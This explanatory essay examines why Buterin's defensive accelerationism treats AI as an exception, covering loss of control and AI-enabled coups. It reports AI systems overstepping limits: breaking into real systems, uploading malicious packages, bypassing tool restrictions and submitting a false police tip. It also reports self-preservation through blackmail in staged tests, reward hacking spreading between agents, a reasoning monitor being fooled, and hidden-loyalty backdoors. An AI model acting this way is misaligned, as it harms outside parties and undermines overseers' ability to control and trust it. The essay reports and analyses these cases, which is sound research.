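# Why defensive accelerationism (d/acc) makes an exception of AI: the danger of misaligned systems and the danger of centralized human control

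## What is d/acc, and how does it treat AI differently?

Defensive accelerationism (d/acc) is a view about which technologies people should hurry to build. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, proposed it in *My techno-optimism*, an essay he published on his website on 27 November 2023. He wants technology to advance faster, with the extra effort going into inventions that protect people without giving more power to a central authority, such as a vaccine that any modern clinic can make from published instructions. Buterin says the "d" stands for defence, decentralization, democracy and "differential", the last meaning that some technologies deserve more of a push than others. He thinks the usual mistake with most technologies is to go too slowly, but he makes an exception of the most powerful artificial intelligence (AI) because he thinks going ahead with it in the wrong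 way could end human freedom, or humanity.

Buterin wrote the essay in reply to *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (Andreessen, 2023), which the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen had published six weeks earlier. Andreessen held that technology is the only lasting source of growth, that more technology can solve any material problem, and that markets organize the work better than any planner. He made no exception for AI. He wrote that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives" and called the deaths that a blocked AI would have prevented a form of murder. Buterin agrees with much of this but disagrees about the direction technology should take. He argues that some technologies make the world better much more reliably than others, and that the pursuit of profit alone will not select them.

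### The presumption against delay

Buterin starts with the harm done by delaying technology. His main evidence is a chart of life expectancy over the past century in rich and poor countries. Both world wars, the Spanish flu and China's Great Leap Forward appear as dips, but the gains from better food, sanitation and medicine are far larger. He also argues that bioethicists and drug agencies err towards caution because twenty deaths in an experiment are seen as a tragedy, while 200,000 deaths from a late treatment are seen as a statistic. He thinks arguments against growth have a dark history too, and blames the "limits to growth" thesis of the 1970s for helping to inspire forced sterilizations in India. Anyone who wants to slow a technology therefore has to overcome a strong presumption against doing so, and Buterin says he himself argues for slowing down "with a heavy heart".

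He added a practical argument in *d/acc: one year later* (2025). Unless some authority can police everyone, a society that agrees to stand still is unstable, because whoever cheats most cleverly gets ahead. He grants that restraint can work for a while, as with nuclear non-proliferation, but doubts that it can work forever.

Buterin still allows exceptions to this presumption. His examples are environmental: the smog that choked London in 1952, acid rain, and the hole in the ozone layer. Newer technology often fixes problems that older technology caused, but only because people set out to fix them, through public pressure, research money and treaties. The researcher Michael Nielsen shares the unease about slowing technology in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism* (Nielsen, 2023), published two days after the essay. But he points out that progress sometimes consists of giving a technology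 up, as people did with asbestos and with CFCs, the gases that damaged the ozone layer. Buterin's ozone example supports this point. The layer is recovering because governments agreed to phase out a profitable product. Deliberate restraint was therefore part of d/acc from the beginning, even if Buterin accepts it reluctantly. Nielsen also notes that Buterin says markets need steering but never says which changes to the market would do it.

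### Defence and freedom

Buterin chooses which direction technology should take by looking at the offence-defence balance, meaning whether a technology makes it easier to attack people or to protect them. Tools for engineering deadly viruses favour attack, while clean indoor air and quick vaccines favour defence. Fewer people die when the balance shifts towards defence. Buterin thinks free and democratic government also lasts longer where attack is hard, and he gives this benefit equal weight.

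Buterin's evidence is geographical. Switzerland leaves much of its power with its cantons and settles major questions by referendum, and it has survived among stronger neighbours partly because mountains protect it. Zomia, the highland region of Southeast Asia that the scholar James C. Scott described, sheltered communities that lived without a state. The open Eurasian steppe had no such protection, and Buterin calls it the opposite of a utopia of good government. In the 2025 text he explains that where attack is easy, people fight until the strongest wins and rules, or someone becomes everyone's protector and never steps down.

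The same reasoning applies to everyday coercion. If computers are secure, governments have less reason to invade people's privacy to catch hackers. If vaccines arrive quickly, officials have less reason to punish people who spread a disease.

Three landscapes chosen to fit the thesis can't establish a general rule about history. Buterin himself gives an awkward case, the medieval castle, which was an excellent defence but protected its lord from his own peasants as well as from rival lords. Defence makes people freer when many of them hold it, so the definition of d/acc has to include decentralization and democracy too. Buterin also admits that technologies don't all sort neatly into offensive and defensive. Nuclear weapons favour attack, for example, while nuclear power favours neither side. Writers in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, had already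 proposed the underlying idea as "differential technology development", which means speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones. Nielsen reads Buterin's essay as an account of what it would mean to take that idea seriously.

### Why AI is the exception

Buterin concedes that pessimists about technology have a poor record. The printing press, the telephone, contraception and the aeroplane all upset the existing order and met opposition, and he judges that the opponents were wrong on balance each time. The presumption against delay would cover AI too if it were comparable to these inventions, but he compares it to much rarer events. He calls AI "a new type of mind" with a serious chance of overtaking human mental faculties, and likens it to humans surpassing monkeys, multicellular life surpassing single cells, the origin of life itself, and perhaps the Industrial Revolution.

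Buterin's exception for AI depends on that choice of list. A reader who expects AI to remain a tool (Andreessen calls it a "universal problem solver") can accept all of Buterin's history and still reject the exception. Buterin calls the case for extinction a speculative hypothesis with many steps, but argues that it deserves at least some worry because it has survived more than a decade of scrutiny.

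He gives three reasons for special care:

- **Extinction.** A superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field, might kill everyone, since almost any goal would give it cause to gather resources and remove threats to itself.
- **Humans as pets.** Even a benevolent superintelligence might leave people with nothing important to decide.
- **Rulers without limits.** AI could free a government from its dependence on human officials and soldiers, whose limited attention and occasional refusals have always restrained tyrants.

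The first danger, extinction, arises from a failure of alignment, which means making an AI pursue the aims that its makers and users intend. Tyranny could occur without such a failure, because an AI that follows instructions perfectly could follow a dictator's. These two dangers have driven most of the later policy debate, and the following sections cover them.

Buterin worries that humans could become AI's pets even if nobody abuses AI and it harms nobody. He asked people to name a depiction of a future with superintelligent AI that they would want to live in. The most common answer by far was the Culture, the interstellar civilization in Iain Banks's novels, where people live for centuries in comfort. But machines known as Minds run everything there, and the human characters mostly carry out the Minds' errands. Buterin finds *Star Trek*, where the computers obey the crew, no more convincing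 as a forecast. He argues that a human commander would be less intelligent and less well informed than the machine, so societies that let the machine decide would outcompete those that did not. The machine might also persuade people to free it. Buterin asks the reader to imagine being the legal slave of an eight-year-old child, and to consider whether it would be so hard to get the child to sign a release.

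Nielsen finds this plausible but too sweeping. Computers play chess far better than any person, and chess is highly competitive, yet humans still run the game and hold the world title. However, the championship stays human because its organizers admit only humans, and companies and armies compete under no such rule. Unless somebody imposes one, Buterin's point about competition stands. Nielsen also replies that large impersonal systems already shape most of what people do, so life under the Minds would extend a familiar condition. That may be true, but it is not much comfort. Buterin's remedy is augmentation, AI that extends a person's thinking while the person keeps deciding at each step.

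### Between e/acc and calls to stop

The name d/acc plays on e/acc, "effective accelerationism", the view that technology, including AI, should advance as fast as possible. Beff Jezos and bayeslord (2022), writing under pseudonyms, laid out its theory in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*. They describe capitalism as a form of intelligence that adapts to new technology better on its own than under any regulator's direction, and they declare "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate" for life and intelligence. Buterin calls d/acc a far more selective subspecies of e/acc, and he agrees with the movement that drug approval is too slow.

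Buterin disagrees with these two writers about machines replacing humans, which he sees as a catastrophe and they see as the next step of evolution. He also distrusts the movement's enthusiasm for military technology, because its supporters seem to assume that the strongest power, currently the United States, will reliably be on the right side.

In the 2025 text, Buterin tests his definition by dropping one ingredient at a time. Without the preference for defence, the programme becomes a decentralized e/acc. It may prevent one feared group from ruling the world, but it leaves everyone exposed to attack and has no good answer to AI that disempowers humans as a whole. Without decentralization, the programme entrusts safety to a central authority that may itself be the source of the danger. Without acceleration, people forgo the benefits of growth and still have to stop those who cheat on the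 slowdown.

The last of these is his general objection to calls for a halt, but it is harder to defend for AI. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, argues in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (2026) that people helping to build something that might kill everyone should stop, and ideally urge others to stop, unless they have a very good reason to continue. Buterin complained in 2023 that such a message gives developers nothing to do. He hoped d/acc would attract more of them because it tells them to build, and to build profitably, but to choose carefully what they build.

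### Three texts, 2023 to 2026

Vitalik Buterin has moved closer to the people who want to stop AI development, and his three main texts show how. *My techno-optimism* (27 November 2023) defines d/acc and explains why it makes an exception of AI, but has much less on how to hold back dangerous AI.

In *d/acc: one year later* (5 January 2025), Buterin responded to the criticism he found most compelling. Critics said that d/acc would suit a world with 50 years to prepare, but that human-level AI might be three years away and superintelligence another three years after that, so somebody also had to slow the dangerous work. Buterin admitted that he had offered only "vague appeals" on that point. He proposed making people legally liable for harm caused by AI and, if that proved too weak, building the means to cut the world's available computing power for a year or two.

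Buterin posted the latest text, *Contra Scott on SURA*, on 28 November 2026 and labelled it "medium confidence". He observes that AI had by then gone from chatbots to proving the Riemann hypothesis in two years, and he describes two schools of thought about what comes next. One expects a change as large as the Industrial Revolution, with some work still left to humans for now. The other thinks AI capable of destroying the world may be less than three years away.

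SURA, the acronym in the title, stands for "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness". It advises staff at frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable AI, to quit and publicly explain why if they think the work is reckless. The essayist Scott Alexander opposes SURA and wants to keep open a fallback, "Plan C", in which safety-minded companies build a lead, pause together near the dangerous point and spend the time on alignment. Buterin, who counts Alexander among his heroes, objects that this amounts to the same thing as a nationalist race for AI, since both plans rely on the good side getting there first.

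In the same post, Buterin expresses sympathy for companies, many of them Chinese, that publish open weights. Weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how a model behaves. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) distinguishes open weights, which anyone can download and run, from open source, which also includes the training data and code. Most frontier developers keep their best models closed and sell access over the internet.

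The UK government's AI Security Institute estimated in July 2026 that the leading open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by four to seven months in cyber capabilities (Hedlin, 2026, *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*). If that gap holds, a hacking ability that a frontier developer restricts today could be free to download within a year.

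## Why does d/acc fear AI that escapes human control?

Buterin's most serious reason for making an exception of AI is loss of control, in which humans can no longer correct or stop an AI that pursues aims its makers did not intend. His 2023 essay argues that almost any goal would lead a superintelligence to seek resources and protect itself, and nobody knows how to make it care about humans reliably in situations its makers did not foresee. Because d/acc opposes delay by default, this danger can justify an exception only if the argument holds up reasonably well.

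### Why almost any goal could turn an AI against people

The first step is what researchers call instrumental convergence, the tendency of agents with very different final goals to share intermediate ones. Even without any hostility towards humans, an AI that proves theorems and an AI that sells shoes would both do better with more computers, more money and a guarantee that nobody will switch them off.

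The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has studied the alignment of advanced AI for two decades, makes the strong version of the argument in *The Problem* (2025). MIRI uses the chess program Stockfish as a model. Stockfish captures pieces and limits its opponent's choices because this helps it win, and when a move spoils its plan, it looks for another way to win. MIRI expects a superintelligence to pursue a fixed aim with flexible tactics in the same way, because no AI could finish a long and difficult project without persisting and adapting to obstacles. Companies are deliberately building this persistence into their products because it is useful.

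The danger begins when people get in the way of an AI's goal, for example by trying to change that goal or switch the AI off. MIRI concludes that an AI that became powerful before it had the right goal would resist being corrected. It would do so even without a survival instinct, because it couldn't achieve its current goal if it were changed or shut down.

One response is to make care for humans part of the AI's goal, a task MIRI divides in two. Outer alignment means choosing the right goal, which is hard because people value many things and leave most of them unstated. Inner alignment means getting the chosen goal into the system at all, which MIRI considers the more basic difficulty. Developers train a modern AI by adjusting an enormous set of numbers until its behaviour looks right. They don't write its aims into it, and they can't tell from the numbers what it will pursue in other situations.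 MIRI compares this process to evolution, which selected human ancestors only for passing on their genes but gave them a taste for sugar and fat that served them well until people invented junk food.

Small failures of this sort are common. The philosopher David Thorstad (2026) lists several in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, although he rejects the larger argument. One agent, rewarded for reducing the number of dry tomato plants it could see, learned to put a bucket over its head. Another had learned to open chests with keys, but where keys were plentiful, it collected them and ignored the chests.

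### No survivors and no second attempt

Buterin considers AI a graver danger than other catastrophes because it could leave no survivors. He expects islands of civilization to survive a man-made pandemic, a nuclear war or the worst of climate change, and to rebuild. But a superintelligence that had turned against humanity could, unlike a virus, seek out the survivors, and Buterin thinks even Mars might not be safe. MIRI adds that a superintelligence might kill everyone without trying to, since self-replicating machines could multiply until their heat and waste made the Earth uninhabitable, perhaps within a few months.

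Some optimists hope that trade would protect people from a more capable AI, since economists have long known that even a party that is better at everything can gain by trading with a weaker one. MIRI answers that trade protects the weaker party only while the stronger one gains more by trading than by taking over, just as people did not go on trading with horses once they had cars.

D/acc usually relies on people repairing a technology's harms with the next version, but nobody would be left to do that if the first failure to control AI caused human extinction. London's smog and the thinning ozone layer did their damage over years, while scientists measured it and governments negotiated. The people who fixed those problems had lived through them.

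MIRI calls this the need to succeed on the "first critical try" and argues that practice on weaker systems can't remove that need. A weak AI has no real chance of taking over, so its good behavior is little evidence of what a stronger AI would do if it had the chance. MIRI compares this to giving somebody power in a board game, while they know you are watching, to judge whether they would abuse great power.

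The strength of this objection depends on how abruptly AI would escape human control. If additional computing power brings diminishing returns, an escaped AI might be only somewhat stronger than the versions still under control, and people who held most of the world's computers and weapons could use those versions to contain it. The first failure would then be a disaster that people could learn from. Recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, could make the escaped AI too strong to contain if it happened fast enough.

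MIRI's research leaders put the chance of extinction above 90% unless governments step in aggressively and soon. That estimate is hard to justify from the argument for AI catastrophe alone. Thorstad works from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's version of the argument, which has six steps, from the feasibility of powerful AI agents to a permanent catastrophe. If each step had a 95% chance of holding given the ones before it, the chance that all six hold would be only about 74%. MIRI defends its estimate by arguing that many routes lead to extinction, so blocking one wouldn't prevent it. Buterin makes no such estimate and argues only that some worry is justified.

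### Would a power-seeking AI seek that much power?

Thorstad accepts that power is useful for many goals, but denies that we can infer from this what an agent will do. Money would help him with many of his goals, yet he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. The argument for extinction risk depends on an AI that would permanently disempower humanity for the sake of its goals. An AI that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would also be misaligned, but it wouldn't worry anyone.

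Some researchers have tried to settle the matter with mathematics. In the best-known attempt, from 2021, Alexander Turner and colleagues studied an idealized agent that moves between a finite number of states and collects a reward in each. They define the power of a state s as:

Power(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × the average of [V(s) − R(s)]

Here V(s) is the largest total reward the agent can collect from s onwards, R(s) is the reward for s itself, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets the weight given to later rewards. The average is over the goals the agent might have, so a state has high power if it is a good starting point for many goals. Turner and colleagues proved that if one state offers every option that another does, plus others, it has at least as much power under most ways of shuffling the rewards among the states.

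Suppose an agent can either shut down for good or enter a room with three states and stay in whichever it prefers. If we randomly assign four different rewards to shutdown and the three states, shutdown gets the highest reward one time in four. The other three times, a patient agent has reason to keep running.

Thorstad objects that this argument counts possible goals without showing which goals an AI will have. An agent acts on its actual rewards, whatever a reshuffled set would favour. He also applies the same reasoning to an example in which the shutdown state is replaced with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can enter but never leave. Dreamland now offers the most options, so most agents should go in and stay there, which would make the danger easy to prevent. If a clever agent would see through this trick, then counting states is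 a poor guide to behaviour. Avoiding shutdown also falls far short of conquering the world.

This is a good objection to the theorem, but MIRI's case rests instead on the claim that developers can't control which goals their training produces. Thorstad's evidence against that claim is weaker. He points out that language models understand what people mean far better than the simple agents in the textbook failures. He told GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, that its sole aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible, and asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up the research. The model refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

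MIRI replies that an AI can pass an ethics test without having the values it describes, and recent evidence supports MIRI on this narrow point. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reported in September 2026 that Claude Fable 5 had fixed prices in a business simulation and rationalized doing so, although it had previously described price-fixing as unethical.

The psychologist Steven Pinker disputes an earlier step in the argument. He thinks it wrongly treats intelligence as a single quantity that can keep rising, when any real system is good at some problems and bad at others and can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. Scott Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, answers that each generation of models has been better than the last at nearly everything, and that there is no good reason to expect a ceiling just below human level. Progress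 since 2022 supports Alexander. That year, Pinker doubted that larger models would overcome blunders such as miscounting trophies on a table. By October 2026 an OpenAI model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow.

Pinker's remark about experiments is more convincing. MIRI itself accepts that thinking ten thousand times faster would not produce technology ten thousand times faster, because tests take time. It expects a superintelligence to get by with fewer tests, as the designers of space probes do, and to prefer tiny machines or microbes that work quickly. That may be right, but it is a guess about untried engineering, and much of the confidence that a superintelligence could kill everyone depends on it.

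### What AI systems did in 2026

Until recently, most evidence of AI acting against its makers came from staged tests. In 2025, Anthropic placed Claude Opus 4 in a simulated company, where it read emails suggesting that it would be shut down. In one run, it threatened to reveal a fictional executive's affair. The Jerusalem Post reported blackmail and similar misconduct in up to 96% of the tested scenarios, with comparable behavior in other companies' models.

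This looks like the self-protection that instrumental convergence predicts. But Anthropic traces it mainly to internet text that portrays AI as evil and bent on survival, according to Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*, and the company says its newer models no longer do it. If the model was imitating these portrayals, developers can remove the cause more easily than if the behaviour follows from having goals at all. However, Anthropic's later case studies still describe models that disobeyed a user's instructions in order to protect another model or influence an evaluation.

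The incidents that companies disclosed in 2026 involved real computers. In July Anthropic admitted that its models had broken into outside systems during hacking tests. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reported that a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment open to the internet. The instructions described a simulation without internet access and asked the model to retrieve a "flag", a piece of secret data on a fictional target.

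Claude Mythos 5 went furthest. It looked for payment credentials and cryptocurrency to buy a phone number, which it needed to open an email account. When that failed, it found a free email service, registered with PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software, and uploaded a malicious package. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used login details from one of them to enter a security company's database. An AI with a harmless goal sought money, accounts and access because they would help it reach that goal, which is instrumental convergence on a small scale.

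Anthropic first attributed the incidents to operational mistakes, because the models' written reasoning kept referring to a simulation. It withdrew that explanation in September, after its researchers restarted Mythos 5 from points in the log and edited the evidence in front of it. Stronger signs that the internet was real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm but hardly changed what it did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. One of Anthropic's monitors, which reads the models' reasoning, would have missed the attack because it accepted that reasoning too.

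In the same assessment, however, Anthropic found no sign that the models coordinated, evaded oversight or had any goal beyond the exercise. In a simulated version of the incident, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models were willing to do so only after correctly stating that the environment was a simulation, so their lower rate may not carry over to the real world.

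The UK's AI Security Institute also tested Mythos 5, deliberately allowing internet access. In nine of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

All these tests asked for hacking and ran without the usual safeguards. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, covers a wider range of work and milder behaviour. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, reached data protected by a token or fee, and used link-shortening services to get around limits on its web-fetching tool. Anthropic judged the impact minimal and the behaviour much less severe than the break-ins.

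In one case that became public in more detail, the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police site on 18 July. Its task was to invent and carry out examples of things people do on web pages. The site marked the tip as spam, and the police learned of it only when Anthropic told them in October, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Anthropic called most of the behaviours "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping when it can't complete a task. MIRI expects this trait in any AI that can finish long projects, so the report is relevant to its argument even though the damage was slight.

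Anthropic responded by ending live web access for its internal evaluations, according to *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026). It had already paused some training and security testing, and OpenAI had paused some work on its models over safety concerns, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (1 September 2026). Later in September, OpenAI disclosed six reports of "unexpected or concerning" behaviour of its own.

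### Cheating that spreads

Reward hacking, a more ordinary fault in which a model earns a passing score by exploiting flaws in the grading, may lead to more serious ones. IBTimes UK, in *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'*, described an Anthropic experiment from November 2025 in which a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks went on to hide its intentions and sabotage safety tools, though nobody had trained or told it to.

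In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026), Sumer Vaid, a researcher at Harvard Business School, tested whether cheating can also pass between agents without further training. Vaid ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code would fail. The agent could submit correct code anyway or report the fault, but was told not to write code just to pass the faulty test.

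Among agents running on one OpenAI model, 7% cheated when working alone. When agents could see a teammate's cheat labeled "accepted" in a shared record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Even when an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, 59 of the 172 agents who saw them in the record still cheated.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, planted one persistent cheater in each, and let every agent see the work of six neighbours. Cheating rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. When honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, the final cheating rate was 12%.

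Vaid's main explanation is that these agents, which were not plotting, took acceptance as permission to cheat. Among agents that had not seen any others cheat, 30 of 68 cheated after reading one sentence saying that code that passes the visible tests is accepted, compared with 4 of 68 that did not read it. The models also differed. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid supplied the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem, so the figures may not hold for other work. But with the same weights and the same rule in its instructions, a model behaved well alone and badly among other agents. A developer that tests its models one at a time would not discover this.

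### From present models to superintelligence

The fall from 80% to 30%, and the apparent end of the blackmail, are examples of the cycle of failure and repair that d/acc relies on. The cycle worked because the failures were small, developers could see them, and the models could not prevent their own retraining. A superintelligence might meet none of these conditions, so the improvement is some evidence about Claude but much weaker evidence about the first AI that could win a contest with its makers.

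MIRI would go further and give the good behaviour of weaker systems almost no weight. This protects its argument from reassuring evidence. But if nothing that happens before the critical point can count against the theory, then observation can't justify a figure above 90% either, and the estimate has to rest on theory, where Thorstad's objections apply.

The 2026 record does support a more modest worry, that developers don't yet know how their models will act in situations they failed to imagine. This was Buterin's point about giving an AI a lasting care for humans. Anthropic's testing before release, for example, had not revealed misalignment this severe, partly because the company had never tried a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution. This worry is enough to justify Buterin's exception, though it doesn't show how likely extinction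 is.

Michael Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, thinks the debate focuses too much on whether an AI would go rogue. To him, the basic danger is the power superintelligence would confer, along with the lower barriers to making dangerous technologies. People who find a rogue machine implausible therefore mistakenly dismiss the whole risk. Much alignment research, though well meant, may speed the development of catastrophic capabilities, since an AI that reliably follows instructions is also more useful to someone who wants to do harm.

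## Why does d/acc fear AI that obeys only a few people?

Buterin would fear even an AI that did exactly what its owner asked. His other main reason for making an exception of AI is the danger of centralized human control, in which a government, a company or a small group uses AI to hold power that nobody else can check. People who want power have always depended on others to do work for them, but with AI they only have to own the machines that do it.

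In 2024 Buterin told the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours that many people's biggest fear about AI is a totalitarian world government, and he described the worst case as a "Big Brother from which there is no escape". He thinks his essay found readers on both sides of the debate partly because he took that fear seriously.

### Distance and attention

Buterin starts from a Chinese proverb, "the sky is high, the emperor is far away". Even a despot could not watch every village in a large empire. He ruled through local agents who carried out his orders loosely, which left people some practical freedom. Buterin admits that this also left local bosses free to rob and oppress, but it limited the harm a bad emperor could do. Modern transport then made distance matter less, which he thinks helped produce the totalitarian empires of the 1940s. Human attention was still scarce, because somebody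 had to read the letters and listen to the telephone calls.

East Germany shows how much that took. The historian Jens Gieseke, in *Anatomie der Staatssicherheit*, puts the full-time staff of its secret police, the Stasi, at about 91,000 at the end. The staff more than doubled between 1968 and 1982, and he finds that little limited this growth except the supply of people and money. When both ran short, Erich Mielke, the minister in charge, told his departments in January 1983 to make do with the staff they had. He cited the strained economy and the small number of young people reaching working age, and added that so large a staff was itself a security risk. Growth slowed at once and stopped in 1987.

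In addition to its employees, the Stasi had about 189,000 unofficial informers in 1989, one for every 89 East Germans, according to the Stasi-Mediathek, an online collection of its records. At that ratio, the population was about 16.8 million, so the Stasi had one full-time employee for every 185 people.

Buterin's own example is a company. OpenAI, he wrote in 2023, served more than 100 million customers with 500 employees. He fears that the same technology will let "a 500-person political elite, or even a 5-person board" keep an iron grip on a whole country. (He was writing in the month when OpenAI's own board fell out with its chief executive.)

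| | Staff | People covered | People per staff member |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI in Buterin's example | 500 | 100 million customers | 200,000 |
| Stasi, full-time staff | 91,000 | 16.8 million citizens | 185 |
| Stasi, staff and informers | 280,000 | 16.8 million citizens | 60 |

By this measure, each OpenAI employee covered about a thousand times as many people as a Stasi employee did, and 84 people could have handled all of East Germany. This comparison overstates the difference, because serving people is much easier than policing them. OpenAI's customers came willingly and typed out their thoughts, while the Stasi had to open letters, tap telephones and talk neighbours into informing. The Stasi's 91,000 staff also included a guard regiment, the leaders' bodyguards and spies working abroad, and OpenAI's 500 did not include the people who ran the data centres it rented from Microsoft. Most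 importantly, a chatbot company never has to arrest anyone. AI could do most of a regime's reading and listening, but the regime would still need people or robots to make arrests.

A better measure is how much surveillance AI could do. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), a study published by the Oxford research institute Forethought, starts from a forecast that the largest AI company will have enough computing power for about 10²³ operations per second by 2030. Estimates for the human brain range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations per second. If AI used computing power as efficiently as a brain does, the company could run between a million (10²³ ÷ 10¹⁷) and ten billion (10²³ ÷ 10¹³) copies of a human-level AI. That range is too wide to be much of a forecast, although the three researchers think the upper end is more plausible. But even a million copies would be eleven times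 the number of Stasi employees, they would work day and night, and Mielke's worry about small generations would no longer apply.

### People who refuse

The East German regime collapsed in 1989 even though its files and informers were still in place. Surveillance was not enough to save it, because it also needed people willing to use force. On the night of 9 November, Harald Jäger, a Stasi officer at a Berlin border crossing, opened the gate to a growing crowd after his superiors failed to give him clear orders.

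A tyrant has always had to act through soldiers and clerks, and some of them stall, look away or refuse. Buterin gives examples of such a "human in the loop" checking a government's power, including the opening of the Berlin Wall, the prevention of nuclear wars and the saving of lives during the Holocaust. A tyrant also has to give these people a reason to act. Buterin quotes a pseudonymous writer, 0xAlpha, who points out that even Hitler spent years persuading Germans to fight before he could start his war. Rulers' excuses are often lies, but having to find one slows them down. Buterin suggests that a dictator with an army of robots could get drunk at ten in the evening, take offence at something on Twitter at eleven and have an invasion fleet over a neighbour's border before midnight.

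The possibility that people will refuse orders can deter a plotter even if refusal is rare, because he has to plan for it in advance. Refusal has a poor record as a safeguard once orders are given. During the Holocaust, few people saved lives and a great many did what they were told. But Davidson and colleagues observe that mature democracies rarely see even an attempted military coup, because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. An officer who can't count on his own battalion doesn't attempt a coup. If the battalion consists of machines that obey him, he doesn't have to worry that it will refuse.

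Davidson and colleagues add that a new ruler could later replace even the supporters who brought him to power. Anyone asked to help with such a coup therefore has a selfish reason to refuse while their help is still needed.

Ordinary citizens have had a less visible hold over governments, which needed them as workers and taxpayers. Davidson told 80,000 Hours that AI would probably reverse this, because a country would no longer need a healthy population with power of its own to compete. He also said that, historically, democracy is more the exception than the rule. In the study, he and his co-authors compare the effect to the "resource curse", in which governments funded by oil or minerals often become less accountable because they don't depend on their people's taxes. A government funded by taxes on AI companies might become less accountable for the same reason.

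### How a coup with AI might work

Davidson and colleagues report that military and other elites carried out more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, so the ambition to seize power is fairly common. They find that three things would change if AI surpassed the best human experts at weapons design, hacking, strategy and persuasion.

One danger is AI that is openly loyal to a single person. A head of state is often the formal commander of the armed forces, so his request for military AI that follows his orders can seem proper. People may also hesitate to let a machine decide whether an order is lawful, and in a war or a pandemic there would be little time to argue about it.

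Another danger is a hidden loyalty. Kwon and colleagues, whose follow-up paper Forethought summarizes in *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, say a model has one when somebody has deliberately caused it to advance a particular party's interests without disclosing this. In the simplest form, the model takes one fixed action in response to a trigger the attacker chose. In the most dangerous, it judges for itself when and how to help that party. Researchers have already trained models that conceal an aim until they can act on it. Davidson and colleagues thought in 2025 that nobody could yet put a hidden loyalty into a prominent model unnoticed, because the work would take too many people. They expect this obstacle to disappear once AI does the research. A chief executive could then tell an AI workforce to make the next generation of models loyal to him. Those models would pass the loyalty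 on to their successors, and eventually one of these would be designing weapons for the army.

The last is exclusive access. As training costs rise, fewer companies can stay at the frontier, and a government might merge those that remain. Inside a company, executives might keep the strongest model for themselves on security grounds, while AI replaced the researchers who would otherwise have used it. Davidson and colleagues write that if everyone had such tools, a small group would still find it hard to take over, because others could hold it in check.

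They then describe several routes to power. A president with superior hacking tools could seize control of robots the army had already deployed. Officers could break into the system that advises the rest of the military and make it report that the coup has already succeeded. Coups often succeed because they look inevitable, and in the past a few battalions have been enough if they could keep other forces from intervening.

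A leader could also gain power more slowly, without weapons. Governments usually have more legal powers than they have the staff to use. With cheap AI labour, he could investigate every opponent's taxes and permits while leaving his friends alone, and he could do much of this without breaking a law. This seems the most believable scenario, because it requires the least new technology and each step would look like ordinary administration.

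Davidson puts the chance of an AI-enabled coup at about 10% over the next 30 years, according to the episode description of The Cognitive Revolution's *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*. In the 2024 interview, Buterin put the chance of a terrible outcome from AI, such as extinction, at 8 or 9%. Both numbers are personal judgements, and a coup in one country is a smaller disaster than extinction. But they suggest that people who study these dangers don't consider tyranny the less likely of the two.

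### Companies and states

A company that dominated the AI market could overcharge its customers and drive out its rivals, but market dominance alone would not let it rule anybody. It would have no police, and a court could order its break-up. A head of state already has the police, the army and a legal claim to obedience, but lacks a staff that will go along with anything.

The two would therefore have to seize absolute power in different ways. The head of state would have to replace officials who answer to the law with machines that obey him. The executive would have to use his lead in AI to gain physical force, either by hiding a loyalty to himself in systems the army buys or by building his own army. Davidson and colleagues imagine a company that automates its research, then its factories, and earns trillions of dollars. When the government tries to break it up as a monopoly, the chief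 executive has his robots build thousands of tiny drones and takes over the capital.

That scenario is hard to believe, because the company would have to build factories across the country while its suppliers, its bankers and the intelligence services either suspected nothing or did nothing. Davidson and colleagues reply that a private army is impossible to hide today because human workers would leak the secret, and that an automated factory would have no workers. They may be right about leaks, but a factory also shows up in electricity bills and satellite photographs.

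The distinction matters because competition law and similar remedies address only the danger from company leaders. Breaking up a company makes its chief executive less dangerous but does nothing about a president, and nationalizing it could make a president much more dangerous.

### Persuasion, surveillance and weapons so far

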